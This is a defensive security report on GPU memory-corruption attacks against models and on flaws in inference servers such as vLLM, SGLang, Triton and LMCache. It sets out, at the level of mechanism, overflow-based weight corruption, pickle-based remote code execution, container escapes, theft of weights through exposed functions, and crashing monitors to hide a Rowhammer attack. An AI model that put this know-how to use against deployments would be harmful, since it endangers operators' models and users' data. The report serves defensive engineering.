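Rowhammer requires weak memory cells, but an ordinary programming error can also let an attacker overwrite GPU memory. CUDA programs use an extended form of C++, which does not check whether a write stays inside its buffer. If the code that handles users' input contains an error that lets it write outside a buffer, a remote user might trigger it with one request, without running their own GPU code.

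### Where a GPU kernel keeps its return addresses

A GPU runs the same program on different data in thousands of threads. It groups the threads into *warps* of 32, which normally execute each instruction together. Each thread has its own registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor, and its own stack, which is stored in the same memory chips as the model's weights.

When a GPU kernel calls a function, it needs a *return address*, the location where execution continues afterwards. The compiler often avoids the need for one by copying the function's code into the caller. Otherwise it usually keeps the return address in a register, where a stray memory write can't reach it. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found that the compiler saves the address on the stack, near the function's variables, if the function calls itself or has too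 many variables for the registers. Some programs also keep *function pointers*, the addresses of functions to call later, in tables in ordinary memory.

Suppose a function copies one row of a user's image into a stack buffer that holds 64 numbers, because the programmer assumed that no row would be longer. If a user sends a row of 80 numbers, the last 16 overwrite whatever comes next, which may include the saved return address. If it does, the GPU continues at an address the user chose once the function ends.

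That address can lead to code already in memory, which is *code reuse*, or to instructions that the attacker sent as data, which is *code injection*. Processors and compilers have long made both difficult for CPU programs. NVIDIA's own researchers acknowledge in *cuCatch* that CUDA has "fewer guardrails than CPU platforms", and Guo's tests show which ones it lacks:

| Protection | Usual CPU program | CUDA program |
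|---|---|---|
| The processor refuses to execute data | Yes | No. The GPU's page tables have no setting for it |
| Programs cannot overwrite code | Yes | No. The page tables have a read-only setting, but the driver leaves it off |
| A secret value next to the return address reveals an overflow | Yes | No |
| Code and data load at unpredictable addresses | Yes | Partly. One CUDA library always loads at the same address, and NVIDIA's virtual GPUs do not randomise addresses at all |

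The stacks are not fully private either. Guo and colleagues found that each piece of stack memory has a second address, through which any thread of the program can read or change it. An overflow in a buffer that all threads share can therefore alter a return address on one thread's stack.

### Two attacks on models

In 2021, Park and colleagues published the "mind control" attack, which altered GPU memory so that models in TensorFlow, CNTK and Caffe predicted no better than chance. According to Guo and colleagues, it was the first such attack on deep-learning frameworks, and it showed that programs could overwrite GPU code. The attack used a GTX 950 and a GTX 1050, desktop cards from older generations. Park's group, like others before it, believed that GPUs kept return addresses hidden, off the stack, which would have ruled out the usual way of hijacking a program.

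Guo's group showed in 2024 that this was no longer true. They confirmed that the protections were missing on five newer GPUs (the V100, RTX 2070, RTX 3080, A100 and RTX 4090), with drivers from July 2021 to March 2024. They then attacked image classifiers on an A100 that a virtual machine accessed through NVIDIA's virtual GPU software.

The attacker in this test was a remote user who knew where the weights were in memory. The researchers did not know of a suitable flaw in the frameworks and did not look for one, so they added an overflow bug to code that prepares users' images. A single oversized image could then change the weights. Because the weights stay in memory between requests, every later user would get answers from the damaged model.

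| Model | Normal accuracy | Injected code changes 10% of first-layer weights | Reused code changes 10% | Reused code changes all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 74.90% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 84.93% | 65.33% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.64% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 88.54% |

Injected code did more damage because the attacker could choose the new values, while the reused code happened to write small numbers close to the original weights. Results were similar for three small language models. Injected code reduced their performance to the level of guessing, while reused code lowered the largest model's score on a general-knowledge test from 42.0 to 35.0 percent.

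The main limit of this result is that it relies on a planted flaw. It shows what an attacker could do with an overflow in the right place, but does not show that PyTorch or any other framework has one. The five GPUs also did not include an H100 or B200, although a smaller 2026 test of a defence, described below, corrupted control flow on an H100.

### What has changed since 2024

There is now much better evidence that real GPU software contains memory errors. In *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026) tested 14 CUDA programs by fuzzing, the method that VIA used on drivers. They found 43 previously unknown bugs, 19 of them in commercial libraries, and developers had fixed 40 by the time of publication. The tests covered NVIDIA's closed-source libraries for image decoding and neural networks. The bugs also include reads of uninitialised memory and threads that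 interfere with one another, so not all of them would help an attacker.

Hijacking a return still seems hard in practice. Guo and colleagues noticed that NVIDIA's optimised libraries almost never put return addresses on the stack. In *WarpGuard*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 77 CUDA binaries with 1,343 return instructions. Some returns used addresses that had passed through writable memory, but Santos-Grueiro could not confirm for any third-party program that an attacker could reach such an address and divert it. Function pointers may be an easier target, because several public CUDA programs keep tables of them in GPU memory.

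Earlier attacks of this kind stayed inside the GPU, but in *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues took control of the CPU program that had started the GPU kernel. With recent Linux versions and NVIDIA's open driver, version 535 or later, a GPU kernel can by default access all of that program's memory, so programmers don't have to copy data back and forth. A faulty GPU kernel can therefore overwrite the CPU program's function pointers, even if the program was never designed to share its memory. The researchers demonstrated the attack on PyTorch and Chrome and reported it to NVIDIA in June 2025.

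The SHELL defence limits the GPU to the part of a program's memory that is meant to be shared. It checks access only when the GPU requests a page it does not yet have, so the measured slowdown was negligible. But it requires a modified compiler and driver. An operator whose programs don't need shared memory should turn it off instead.

### Why driver flaws are worse

A hijacked GPU kernel starts with the rights of one program, but the driver's privileged part runs inside the operating-system kernel, which can read and write all the memory of its physical or virtual machine. Every program that uses the GPU, including those in containers, sends requests to the driver. If the driver copies a request without checking its length, the sender may be able to overwrite the operating-system kernel's data, such as the record of the sender's access rights, and gain root access. GPUBreach exploited the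 same driver through false messages from the GPU.

How much an attacker gains from a driver flaw depends on where the driver runs. On the firm's rented B200, the guest has the GPU by passthrough and runs the driver itself. A flaw would expose the whole guest, including its prompts and keys, but the attacker would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the provider's host. If a provider runs customers' containers directly on the host, the same flaw gives one customer control of the host and every other customer's containers.

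NVIDIA and AMD publish security bulletins that list driver flaws and the versions that fix them. The firm has to follow these bulletins itself, because the provider cannot update a driver inside a confidential guest. The severity scores can mislead, because the usual scoring system treats a flaw as less serious if the attacker must already be running a program on the machine, and every customer already does so on a server that runs customers' containers.

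NVIDIA has moved some of the driver's work into the firmware of the GPU System Processor. An overflow in this code corrupts the firmware's memory instead of the operating-system kernel's. Zhu et al. (2017) altered the code on one of an older GPU's auxiliary processors and used it to read and write main memory. The H100's secure boot should prevent this attack.

However, the move does not remove the flaws. The firmware controls the whole GPU, so an attacker who took it over could probably read the weights. Its code is closed, so outsiders can't easily inspect it. The driver also has to treat every message from the firmware as potentially false, or an attacker could go from the firmware back into the operating-system kernel.

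Rewriting the driver in a memory-safe language such as Rust would prevent most overflows, because the language rejects or stops writes outside a buffer. It would not help the driver detect messages that are well-formed but false. Code that controls hardware directly also has to bypass some of the language's checks, so it would still need careful review.

### Finding errors and limiting their effect

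The easiest defence against the oversized image is to check its dimensions on the CPU before starting the GPU kernel. Testing can find places where programmers forgot such a check, and it works better on whole programs than on separate GPU kernels. In nine open-source programs, Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis found all 14 GPU-side bugs with whole-program tests and no false alarms. Testing the GPU kernels separately found only six of the bugs and produced 16 false alarms, mostly because the tests used inputs that the CPU code would have rejected.

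A memory error often causes no crash, so testers also need a tool that detects it. They usually use NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer. In *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the tool's memory checker on 144 small programs, each with one deliberate error. It caught 18 of the errors but none of the 24 in which a read or write strayed from one stack variable into another. Those 24 include the kind of overflow Guo's attack used. The results were the same on an RTX A5000, an A100 and a GH200, which has a Hopper GPU.

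Compute Sanitizer's memory checker mostly detects accesses to memory that belongs to no current object, so it can miss an overflow that runs directly from one live buffer into the next. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a GPU kernel is safe. The companion tool for uninitialised memory caught all four of its test cases.

*Bounds checking* closes this gap by storing the limits of each buffer and comparing every access with them. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues) does this on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs by keeping part of the bounds information in unused bits of each pointer. The average slowdown was 13 percent across 44 speed tests, which included language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. That is low enough to leave the checks on in production for the riskiest code, such as image preparation. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports a slowdown of 2.2 percent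 for a version that does not require recompiling programs, but its design needs changes to the GPU itself.

*Static validation* examines a GPU kernel's machine code before it runs. Honeycomb, a research system, accepts a kernel only if the analysis shows its memory accesses stay within permitted regions, and uses run-time checks where the analysis is inconclusive. This suits a provider that has to run untrusted code. It would not stop an overflow from one buffer to another inside the same region.

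Code signing shows that nobody has altered a GPU kernel before it loads. It offers no protection once an attacker hijacks genuine code, and CUDA does not normally check that the kernel it starts is the one the programmer intended.

*Control-flow integrity* checks each return address or function pointer just before the GPU uses it, so it can stop a hijack even after an overflow has occurred. Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard does this without source code. It compares each return address with a protected record made at the time of the call, and each function pointer with a list of targets permitted at that place in the program. If the address doesn't match, WarpGuard stops the GPU kernel. It blocked the attacks in all the protected test cases, but programs took about nine to ten times as long to run.

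Most of that delay comes from the software that inserts the checks while the program runs. A version that patches the code in advance avoids it, but works only on reviewed code for one GPU generation. It found places it could protect in 17 of 59 binaries. An attacker can also swap one permitted function for another if they are on the same list, and 45 of the lists contained more than one function.

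| Defence | Stops or finds | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer's memory checker | Accesses to memory that no object owns | Most overflows into live buffers | 39% fewer test runs in the same time |
| Bounds checking with CuSafe | Overflows and many uses of expired memory | Bit flips and other changes that involve no faulty access | 13% slower |
| Static validation | GPU kernels that could leave their permitted regions | Overflows within a region | Analysis before loading, some run-time checks |
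| Code signing | GPU kernels altered before loading | Hijacking of genuine code | Very little while the program runs |
| Memory-safe driver code | Most overflows in the driver | False but well-formed messages | A large rewrite |
| Control-flow integrity | Corrupted returns and function pointers | Altered data, swaps between permitted functions | 9 to 10 times the running time |

The firm should combine size checks, whole-program testing and bounds checking for its own GPU kernels. It can do little about NVIDIA's closed libraries beyond testing them with hostile inputs and installing updates promptly. A service that accepts only text probably exposes less of this code than one that also decodes images on the GPU.

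### Recording the path that a program took

A second, unrelated system, *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), reports hijacking instead of blocking it. The researchers, most of whom work at NVIDIA, built it for robots and similar machines, where a separate safety monitor could stop the motors if the software misbehaves. WarpGuard uses *control-flow attestation*, which turns a program's path through its own code into evidence that a verifier can check. Ordinary attestation covers only what the machine loaded.

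The system collects three kinds of records:

- **On the CPU**, it notes each block of instructions that a thread enters. A block is a stretch of code without jumps into or out of its middle.
- **When the CPU starts a GPU kernel**, it records a hash that identifies the GPU kernel, the number of threads, and the place in the CPU program that made the request. A counter ties these details to the GPU's records.
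- **On the GPU**, it notes each block that a warp enters and which threads are active. One thread writes a 16-byte record for the whole warp, which cuts the number of records by up to 32 times. If the threads take different branches, each group makes its own record.

Before deployment, the researchers analyse a clean copy of the program and build a *control-flow graph*, a map of which blocks of code may follow which. The verifier checks that each CPU thread and each warp followed only permitted connections. It also checks that each kernel launch in the CPU program started the right GPU kernel with the right number of threads. Without this launch check, an attacker might make a robot run a genuine but unsuitable model undetected, because the CPU and GPU would both follow valid paths and only the link between them would be wrong.

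Lindenmeier and colleagues repeated Guo's attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with 8 GB of memory. The overflow made one function return into another that should never have run. Both functions belonged to the same GPU kernel, so every recorded location was valid. The verifier raised an alarm because the map had no connection from the first function's return to the second function.

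The prototype automates only this part. It collects the CPU's records but does not check them, and it prints a summary of the launched GPU kernels for someone to read. The researchers explain how the full design would catch a substituted GPU kernel or a wrong thread count, but they did not test this.

The slowdown depends on whether the GPU records every block or only the start of each function:

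| Workload | Slowdown, every block | Slowdown, functions only |
|---|---|---|
| Eight inference models | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |
| SPECaccel, a set of scientific programs | 2.4 to 128 times, average 39.3 | 1.2 to 113 times, average 26.7 |

The image classifier ResNet-50 processed 82 queries per second with function records and about 20 with block records. An object detector processed only one query every four or five seconds with block records, because it produced more records than the CPU could handle. Most of the delay comes from inserting the recording code while the program runs. Some CPUs can trace their own execution with less than 5 percent overhead, but NVIDIA GPUs have no comparable public feature.

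Several kinds of attack would escape the verifier:

- **Altered data.** A changed weight gives a different answer through exactly the same code. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude such attacks inside the GPU, saying that to their knowledge nobody has shown them to be practical. That looks too optimistic after GPUHammer, which ruined a model by flipping one bit in a weight. *Gerrymandering the Warp* (2026) also concerns attacks on CUDA programs through data that does not direct control flow.
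- **Injected code.** The system does not address it, and the researchers confirm that NVIDIA GPUs still cannot mark data as non-executable.
- **Small changes to a GPU kernel.** The paper is inconsistent about its hash. The security analysis describes it as covering every byte of every instruction, but the implementation includes only each instruction's position and type. An attacker could then change a constant inside an instruction without changing the hash. The prototype also uses a fast hash function that was not designed to resist deliberate collisions.
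- **Erased records.** The records wait in GPU memory until the CPU collects them, so a hijacked GPU kernel might alter them first. Collecting them more often shortens this opportunity.
- **Code generated at run time.** PyTorch can create new GPU kernels while it runs, and these do not appear on a map drawn in advance.
- **Flaws in the driver.** The system trusts the operating system, the driver and CUDA.

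For the firm's language model, function records alone might cut output by half or more, so the firm would need at least twice as many GPUs. It would also have to stop PyTorch from generating GPU kernels or find a way to map them. Even then, a hijack lasting a fraction of a second could leave the weights altered, and every later request would still follow a valid path.

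## Securing inference servers and containers

An attacker seldom needs to hijack a GPU kernel to steal a model, because the inference server that starts the kernels already has access to the weights and prompts and accepts untrusted input. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found flaws in vLLM, SGLang and several other servers that let outsiders run their own code on the machine.

Outside data enters an inference server in six places:

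| Part | What it accepts | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Request parser | Prompts, images, videos, settings | Users of the service |
| Tokeniser and chat template | Text, and a template that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects | Users supply the text, the model's publisher the template |
| Model loader | Weights, configuration files, sometimes program code | The model's publisher |
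| Shared-memory interface | Large inputs that a program leaves in memory instead of sending over the network | Programs on the same machine |
| Worker channels | Requests, results and control messages | The server's own processes, sometimes on other machines |
| Monitoring ports | Requests for measurements | The operator's monitoring system |

### When received data runs as code

Processes that work together often exchange program objects, such as lists and tables. The sender turns an object into bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the object from those bytes, a step called *deserialisation*. A format such as JSON can describe only plain values like text, numbers and lists, so a false message can only give the receiver false values.

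Python's built-in serialization format, pickle, can describe almost any object because a pickled message consists of instructions for rebuilding one. Some of these instructions call a named function with given arguments. The format does not restrict the sender to harmless functions, so the sender can name one that starts another program. Unpickling a stranger's message can therefore run the stranger's code with the receiver's access rights.

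Checking the object after it has been rebuilt is too late, because the code has already run. A list of forbidden functions is not much better, because the programmer has to think of every dangerous function in Python. SGLang used such a list, and an attacker could get around it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) included this flaw, CVE-2026-15969, in a notice about six SGLang flaws on 30 July 2026. The reliable remedy is a format that cannot name functions.

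### ShadowMQ: one mistake in many servers

In 2024, Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models, unpickled messages from a ZeroMQ socket that required no login. ZeroMQ is a library for passing messages between processes. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it came from vLLM.

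Anyone who could connect to one of these sockets could run code on the server. Only other workers should be able to connect, but the researchers found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some clearly on production inference servers.

| Software | Identifier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON replaced pickle in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A newer engine without the flaw became the default in May 2025 |
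| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Workers authenticate messages with a shared key since May 2025 |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack, a compact format for plain data, replaced pickle in June 2025 |
| SGLang | None at the time | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project | None | No fix when Oligo published |

The first fixed version of TensorRT-LLM is 0.18.2, according to the news site Cyberwarzone. Its shared key blocks anyone who doesn't have it, but an attacker who takes over one worker gets the key and can then take over any other worker that still unpickles the data it receives. Meta and Modular removed this risk by replacing pickle with another format.

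In May 2026, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another socket that unpickles messages, this time in the part of SGLang that generates images and video. That part's scheduler listens on every network interface by default. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described a third such socket, in an optional backup system for very large models. By then, SGLang's developers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still enabled by default.

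LMCache, a program that stores key-value caches for vLLM and other servers, has the same flaw in versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5. The security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026, when no fix existed. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the cache server listens only on its own machine unless the operator gives it a network address. But the project's Kubernetes example makes it listen on every interface, and its official container images run it as root. An operator who follows the documentation could therefore give root access in the container to anyone who can reach the port.

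Replacing pickle does not make a worker channel safe to expose to untrusted clients. llama.cpp, another inference program, can spread work over several machines, and the channel it uses for this had a memory error that let an attacker crash the server or run code on it without logging in. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists builds from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658 as affected.

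### Triton in 2025

Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server, runs models from many frameworks through separate programs called backends. Its Python backend has two processes that exchange data through a named region of shared memory. Triton also lets customers' programs place large inputs in their own shared memory region and give the server its name.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how three flaws around these features combine:

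1. An oversized request made the Python backend fail, and the error message included the name of its private memory region.
2. An attacker could register that name as if the region were the attacker's own, because Triton did not check who owned it.
3. Ordinary inference requests could then read and write the backend's private memory, including the structures that control its two processes.

Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that a remote attacker without a login could take over the server this way, but did not publish the details of the last step. The attacker could then copy models, read users' data, alter the models' answers or move on to other machines. Servers using other backends could also be vulnerable, because some of those backends use the Python backend internally. Wiz reported the chain in May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.07 on 4 August.

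The same release fixed two flaws in the request parser. An engineer at Trail of Bits found them with a standard tool that searches source code for risky patterns. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) explains that Triton reserved stack memory for every piece of an incoming request without limiting the number of pieces. A request split into enough small pieces used up the stack and crashed the server.

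Both flaws (CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311) scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and affected versions up to 25.06. Most of Triton's functions required no login by default. The engineer tried but failed to turn the crash into code execution, so the demonstrated effect is a loss of availability. At least one of the errors had been in the code for over five years.

Triton version 25.07 is no longer secure enough. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026), published in May, told operators to upgrade to version 26.03 because attackers could bypass Triton's login. *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also rates the flaw's severity at 9.8. By August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) listed every version before 26.05 as vulnerable.

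### vLLM and SGLang in 2026

The most serious flaws of 2026 differ mainly in what an attacker needs to exploit them. Some require only a request, while others require the operator to load the attacker's model.

| Flaw | Affected versions | What the attacker needs | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | Access to a server with a video model | Runs code | 0.14.1 |
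| vLLM, CVE-2026-27893 | 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0 | An operator who loads the attacker's model | Runs code | 0.18.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-41523 | Before 0.22.0 | An operator who loads the attacker's model | Runs code | 0.22.0 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 | Before 0.5.11 | An operator who loads the attacker's model | Runs code | 0.5.11 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-7301 | 0.5.5 and later | Access to the scheduler's socket, with image and video generation on | Runs code | None on 18 May |
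| SGLang, CVE-2026-7302 | 0.5.5 and later | Access to the public interface, with image and video generation on | Writes files wherever the server can | None on 18 May |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | Not published | Access to the backup system's socket | Runs code | None on 16 July |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-15969 | Not published | Network access to the server | Runs code | None on 30 July |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-15978 | Not published | Network access to a server without API keys | Copies all the weights | None on 30 July |

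The version range for the two May flaws comes from their finder, in Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*.

The vLLM video flaw combines two errors that let an attacker run commands through a malicious request. When vLLM could not read an image, it returned an error message that contained a memory address. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that this address cut the number of guesses needed to find the right place in memory from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit an overflow in a video-decoding library to run commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that vLLM requires no login by default and that turning on API keys does not reliably stop the attack.

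An older flaw in vLLM also caused the server to deserialise user-supplied data unsafely. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, the flaw affects versions from 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 and could let anyone with access to the interface crash the server or perhaps run code on it.

Some published models come with their own Python code, which may be malicious, and vLLM has a setting that forbids such code. Three separate errors made the setting unreliable. According to Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization*, the loader ran code named in a model's configuration without checking the setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes two files in vLLM that always allowed such code, whatever the operator had chosen. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes a check written as a Python assertion, a debugging test that Python skips in optimised mode.

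Chat templates can also carry code, because they are small programs written in Jinja2. A server should run them in a sandbox that blocks access to the rest of Python. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* reports that SGLang left out the sandbox in its function for ranking documents, so a model's publisher could run code on any server that loaded the model and used this function. SGLang's maintainers did not respond when CERT/CC tried to coordinate a fix.

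The July notice from CERT/CC also covers flaws that attackers can exploit without introducing outside code. In one, SGLang fetches images from user-supplied addresses without checking where they lead, so a user can make the server read local files or contact internal services. In another, a status page returns the server's API keys if the operator has set only an administrator's key.

CVE-2026-15978 is the worst of them for the owner of a valuable model. SGLang has functions that send weights over the network to other GPUs. Without API keys, a remote attacker could call these functions and receive every weight, with the server working as designed.

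### How a container gets its GPU

Operators usually run an inference server in a container, which by default cannot use the GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives the container access to the GPU and the matching driver libraries through *hooks*, small programs that run while the container starts. The hooks need root privileges on the host to do this, but they also process settings from the container image, which a customer may have written.

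In CVE-2025-23266, one hook inherited environment variables from the image. Some of these variables determine which code a program loads, so a malicious image could make the hook run the image's code as root. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that the attack took only a three-line build file. The containers on a host share its kernel, so root access to the host exposes all of them, including other customers' weights and prompts. The attack arrives with the image, so the server does not have to be reachable from the internet.

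The flaw affects the toolkit up to version 1.17.7. NVIDIA published a fix, version 1.17.8, in July 2025. The GPU Operator installs the toolkit on Kubernetes, and Wiz lists its version 25.3.1 as affected, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists it as fixed. Administrators should therefore check the version of the toolkit itself. Anyone who can't update yet can turn off the faulty hook, which provides compatibility between CUDA versions.

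Wiz had disclosed a similar escape from the same toolkit the year before. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, wherever customers share hardware. On the firm's rented B200, the toolkit runs inside the guest, so an escape, like a driver flaw, would expose the guest but not the provider's host.

A breach in South Korea shows that attackers use GPU software to escape containers. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, which runs the country's National AI Data Center, announced that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the attackers breached containers and that their malware reached a hypervisor. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, some customers' virtual servers then contacted outside addresses.

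NHN Cloud has not said which flaws the attackers used. It is also unclear how they got from the containers to the hypervisor, so outsiders cannot judge whether separate virtual machines would have stopped them. A virtual machine per tenant remains the best barrier available to a renter, but the provider still needs to update its drivers.

### Exposed monitoring

Many GPU operators monitor temperatures, memory use and errors with NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes these figures over the network. In four scans between March and May 2026, the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed them to the internet without a login. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and had over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million. Markovic (2026) reported the research in October in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*.

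About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging functions, which keep a request open for as long as the caller asks. Enough simultaneous requests exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it. Lava first blamed careless operators, then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official container. NVIDIA rated the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, at 8.2 and published a bulletin on 28 July. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists versions up to 4.5.2 as affected.

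The crash cuts off the operator's measurements but does not expose prompts or weights. The best warning of a Rowhammer attack is a rise in corrected memory errors, and an attacker who crashes the exporter first could hide that rise. The monitoring system should therefore raise an alarm when measurements stop arriving. The exporter also publishes the exact GPU model, which would help an attacker find servers with vulnerable cards.

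A flaw in AMD's equivalent tool had a more direct effect. If operators installed the tool from its Debian package, a remote attacker could change the GPU's configuration without logging in. AMD considers the practical risk much lower than it may look, because modern data centres normally restrict network access. Lava's scans give good reason to doubt that, since they showed that many operators had left a comparable tool open.

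### Why confidential computing does not help

The firm's confidential guest keeps the provider out of its memory, but the inference server runs inside that guest and needs the prompts and weights in plaintext. An attacker who runs code in the server has the same access. The processor decrypts memory for the attacker's code just as it does for the rest of the guest, and the GPU accepts commands from that code because they come through the guest's driver.

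An attacker can use the SGLang weight flaw to make the server itself read the weights out of the protected GPU and send them away, without running any code in the guest. Encrypted memory, staging buffers and page-ownership checks would all work as designed during the attack.

Attestation would not reveal the problem either, because the guest is running the software that the firm approved, including its flaw. But the firm can use attestation to enforce updates. The firm's key service releases the weight key only to images on a list, so deleting an outdated image from the list prevents anyone from starting it again with the real weights. A guest that is already running keeps its key, so the firm has to restart it too.

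Confidential mode also makes a break-in harder to investigate, because the provider's security staff cannot inspect the guest's memory. The logs the guest sends out may be the only record of what the attacker took, so the firm has to decide in advance which logs to send.

### A deployment procedure

The steps below assume the firm's single B200, with notes where a larger service differs.

1. **Make an inventory of versions.** It should cover the inference server, any cache service, the container toolkit, the GPU driver and the monitoring tools. It also has to include libraries, since the vLLM video flaw depended on an overflow in a decoder that other developers wrote. The firm should record which optional features are on, because several SGLang flaws matter only with a particular one.

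2. **Turn off what the service does not need.** A text service can do without image and video input, debugging functions and remote loading of models. On SGLang, CERT/CC advises setting SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to "false". A gateway in front of the server should require a login and pass on only the functions that customers use. The gateway needs testing too. In GPUStack, which manages inference servers on a cluster, a gateway on the same machine gave anyone administrator rights, and Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) reports that attackers exploited this flaw.

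3. **Accept weights only in a format that holds nothing but data.** Safetensors, for example, stores a list of names, sizes and positions, followed by the raw numbers. Having a safe file is not enough if the server will also accept an unsafe one. In CVE-2026-15976, SGLang could fall back to loading weights with pickle. The firm should delete such files from its copy of the model, read through the chat template and any code, and then record a hash of the whole directory. The server should load that copy and never fetch a model from a public site.

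4. **Keep worker channels private and authenticated.** On one B200, every worker runs in the same guest, so no channel needs a network address. A service on several machines needs a separate network for its workers, encrypted connections with a key for each worker, and a data-only format. Oligo Security warns against settings that make a socket listen on all interfaces. From a machine elsewhere on the network, the firm should try to connect to every port of the server, and only the gateway should answer.

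5. **Give each process as few rights as possible.** The inference server should run as an ordinary user, with a read-only file system apart from the few directories it has to write to. This would limit a flaw like CVE-2026-7302, which lets an attacker write wherever the server can. If the service decodes images, a separate process without access to the weights should do it. None of this protects the prompts and weights from an attacker inside the server itself.

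6. **Use one virtual machine per tenant.** A provider that runs customers' containers side by side on one operating system relies on the toolkit and the GPU driver having no flaws. Virtual machines on the same hardware can still affect one another, including through timing, which the next section covers.

7. **Limit outbound connections.** An inference server answers requests and rarely needs to open connections of its own. The firm should block all of them except those to its key service, its log server and similar known addresses. This also stops a user from making the server contact internal services.

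The firm should also limit the speed of outgoing traffic. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the 140 GB of weights takes under two minutes:

140 GB × 8 bits per byte / 10 gigabits per second = 112 seconds

Text answers need far less bandwidth. If the server produces 2,500 tokens a second and each takes 300 bytes with its packaging, the answers use 0.75 MB per second. With a limit of 1 MB per second, copying the weights would take about 39 hours, and customers would probably notice slow answers before then. The limit should be enforced outside the guest, because an attacker with root access inside could remove it. The firm can let the provider enforce the limit without trusting it with data, because encrypted traffic can be limited without being decrypted.

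### Setting a patch deadline

A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI models can do much of this work, so operators have reason to expect less time between a fix and the first attack. The models can also search for unknown flaws.

The statistics do not show a flood of new flaws so far. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations an AI model to find flaws in their own software. SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* counted the flaws published each quarter in NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, and found no clear change after the announcement. It adds that many security researchers report a change in their work and that some flaws are probably still secret while developers fix them.

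These counts are a poor guide to how long an operator can wait to patch, because they measure how many flaws developers publish, not how quickly attackers exploit them. They also exclude inference servers. CERT/CC published 11 flaws in SGLang alone between April and July 2026, and its notices don't show whether AI found them.

Official deadlines for fixing software flaws are already short. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to fix a flaw in Ray, a framework for spreading machine-learning work over many machines. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting it by then. If a developer running Ray visited a malicious website, the site's owner could take control of the developer's machine, even if Ray accepted only local connections. The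 flaw had been public since November 2025, so attackers had nine months to exploit machines that had not been updated, whether or not they used AI.

Three days from the release of a fix is a sensible limit for patching any flaw that a remote user can exploit without a login, even if no attacks have been reported. Two weeks may be enough for flaws that require access to the guest, unless attackers are already using them. The hard part of patching a confidential guest is building a new image and registering its measurement, which the firm should rehearse until it takes only hours. Reloading the weights takes less than a minute.

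Many of the flaws above had no fix when they became public, so the firm also needs a rule to turn off the affected feature or close the port the same day, and to take the service offline if neither is possible. Updating is not enough after an attack, because an intruder who has copied passwords or keys can return to a fully patched machine. Suriq advises GPUStack's operators to install version 2.2.2, then revoke API keys they did not create and replace any cloud passwords and keys the server could read.

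## Separating tenants who share an accelerator

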